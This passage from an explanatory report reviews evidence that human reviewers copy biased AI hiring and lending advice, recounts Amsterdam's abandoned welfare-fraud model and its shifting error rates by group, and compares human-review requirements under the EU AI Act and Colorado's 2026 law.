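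Participants had no AI advice for the first job. For the rest they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias towards white candidates at the rate they had measured in three real language models, and reversed it for participants who saw bias in the other direction. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

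| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted only when the AI recommended candidates of a single race, and then only slightly. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, and thinking the advice was poor didn't reliably stop people from following it. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

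The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. The paper calls this a trend. None of its direct comparisons between participants who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant, so employers can't count on such a test to fix the problem.

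The four main candidates were equally qualified, so it was reasonable for participants to use the AI to break a tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have passed over a clearly better candidate. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and a small bias repeated across them adds up to a disparity.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well, which gave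 them a reason to think for themselves.

One group of participants worked without a model's advice. Another got advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored both traits. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

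Participants followed the fair and generic models to the same extent. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Unlike the Americans, these professionals followed the advice only loosely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always doing so. One likely reason is that their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the model. Their independence weakened the influence of the discriminatory and fair models equally. Participants in both experiments failed to distinguish fair advice from unfair advice.

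In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether their choices had turned out well. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants reviewers to correct bias therefore has to say so explicitly.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Some reviewers trust algorithms too much. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Others override algorithms in harmful ways. US judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended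 for release, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong answers more.

Green also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Most of the article's evidence predates today's language models, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) still describe direct comparisons of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring as scarce. However, the Washington and Joint Research Centre experiments, published after Green's article, support its main claim.

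Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt, then shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff who had no say in choosing it. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

Any organisation could collect such evidence about its own reviewers. It could plant cases with wrong recommendations in the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. It could also give different reviewers the same case under different names, as economists did with employers. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors, it has no good reason to treat their approval as a safeguard.

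### What reading cases one at a time can't show

Even flawless reviewers would miss many group disparities. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are so close to the cut-off that either decision about any of them would be reasonable. The model recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A careful reviewer could read all 200 applications and agree with every decision, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200.

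Dividing the work among reviewers makes the gap harder to notice. If ten reviewers each read ten men's and ten women's applications, a typical reviewer would see the model recommend six men and four women, which is unremarkable. Someone has to add up all the reviewers' results, and that person needs the unflagged applications as well as those in the queue.

Looking only at flagged cases can even suggest that the wrong group is at a disadvantage. This happened with a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for its first version:

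| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. An investigator working through the flagged applications could observe only the last row, which would suggest that the model was too hard on Dutch applicants, since more of their flags were false alarms.

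### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which explicitly gave gender or ethnic background. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an employee then checked the flagged applications. A flag did not mean rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city therefore decided that each group should have the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, which is the measure in the second row of the table.

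Before using the model on new applicants, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city compared the errors by group. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

Analysts responded by changing the weight of examples in the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among past applications that had warranted investigation. They did the reverse for applications that had not warranted it. When they tested the retrained model, the gap between the two groups had almost disappeared.

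The city then used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations without becoming noticeably better at finding applications that warranted one. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the pilot. It abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

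Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data. More than half of those examples had warranted investigation, while the city's manual process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model probably started with far too low a threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

This is a rare documented case in which a measured disparity led to a change in the model and then helped end its use. Checking each flagged application could have prevented some wrongful rejections, but only a comparison of the totals showed that the correction had failed. The city also measured again after its fix, even though the test result had been so good.

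The evidence is limited because investigators used their own judgement to decide whether a flag was wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The pilot also replaced manual screening completely, so the city couldn't compare the model with caseworkers over the same months. In earlier data, caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, so ending the pilot may have returned women to a process with a similar bias.

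### Who must review under EU law

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green points out that, read literally, the rule does not cover decisions with even token human involvement.

Article 14 of the AI Act goes further, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations using these systems must provide competent oversight and tell people about the use of AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but this year's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's main list of high-risk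 uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The list includes hiring and credit scoring.

Awareness alone may not achieve much. The Joint Research Centre told participants that a model could lead them to discriminate, and they still followed it as much as they followed the fair model. The Act's separate requirement for providers to monitor performance is better suited to finding disparities, but only if employers share their reviewers' decisions with providers.

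### Colorado's right to reconsideration

Colorado has moved further towards case-by-case review. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law replaces the duties of care and risk assessments with notices, a right to correct inaccurate data and a right to human review (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

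The right covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and several other services. If an automated system materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the company must tell that person within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines in detail. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision
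- have training in conducting such reviews
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- understand the system's purpose, limitations and main factors
- not default to the system's output.

Green complained that none of the surveyed policies defined meaningful oversight, so this is an improvement. The requirement not to default to the system's output will be the hardest to verify, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 99% of the time may be rubber-stamping its decisions or checking a very good system. Planted errors would help distinguish the two.

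The right also has large gaps. Companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and many healthcare organisations and insurers are largely exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the Act confirms that both the developer of a system and the company using it can be liable.

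The Act doesn't require companies to compare outcomes by group, and a right that applies only on request can create a disparity. The screening model selected 75% of the qualified applicants of each sex and rejected the other 150 qualified men and 45 qualified women. Suppose 20% of the rejected men ask for a review but only 10% of the rejected women do, and the reviewers make no mistakes. They will reinstate 30 qualified men and four or five qualified women. The share of qualified applicants who get an interview will rise from 75% for both sexes to 80% for men and about 77.5% for women.

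A reviewer could decide every appeal correctly and still have no reason to suspect a gap between men and women. The employer could find the gap by counting appeals and reversals by sex, and could close it by having someone reread a random sample of rejections from people who never appealed.
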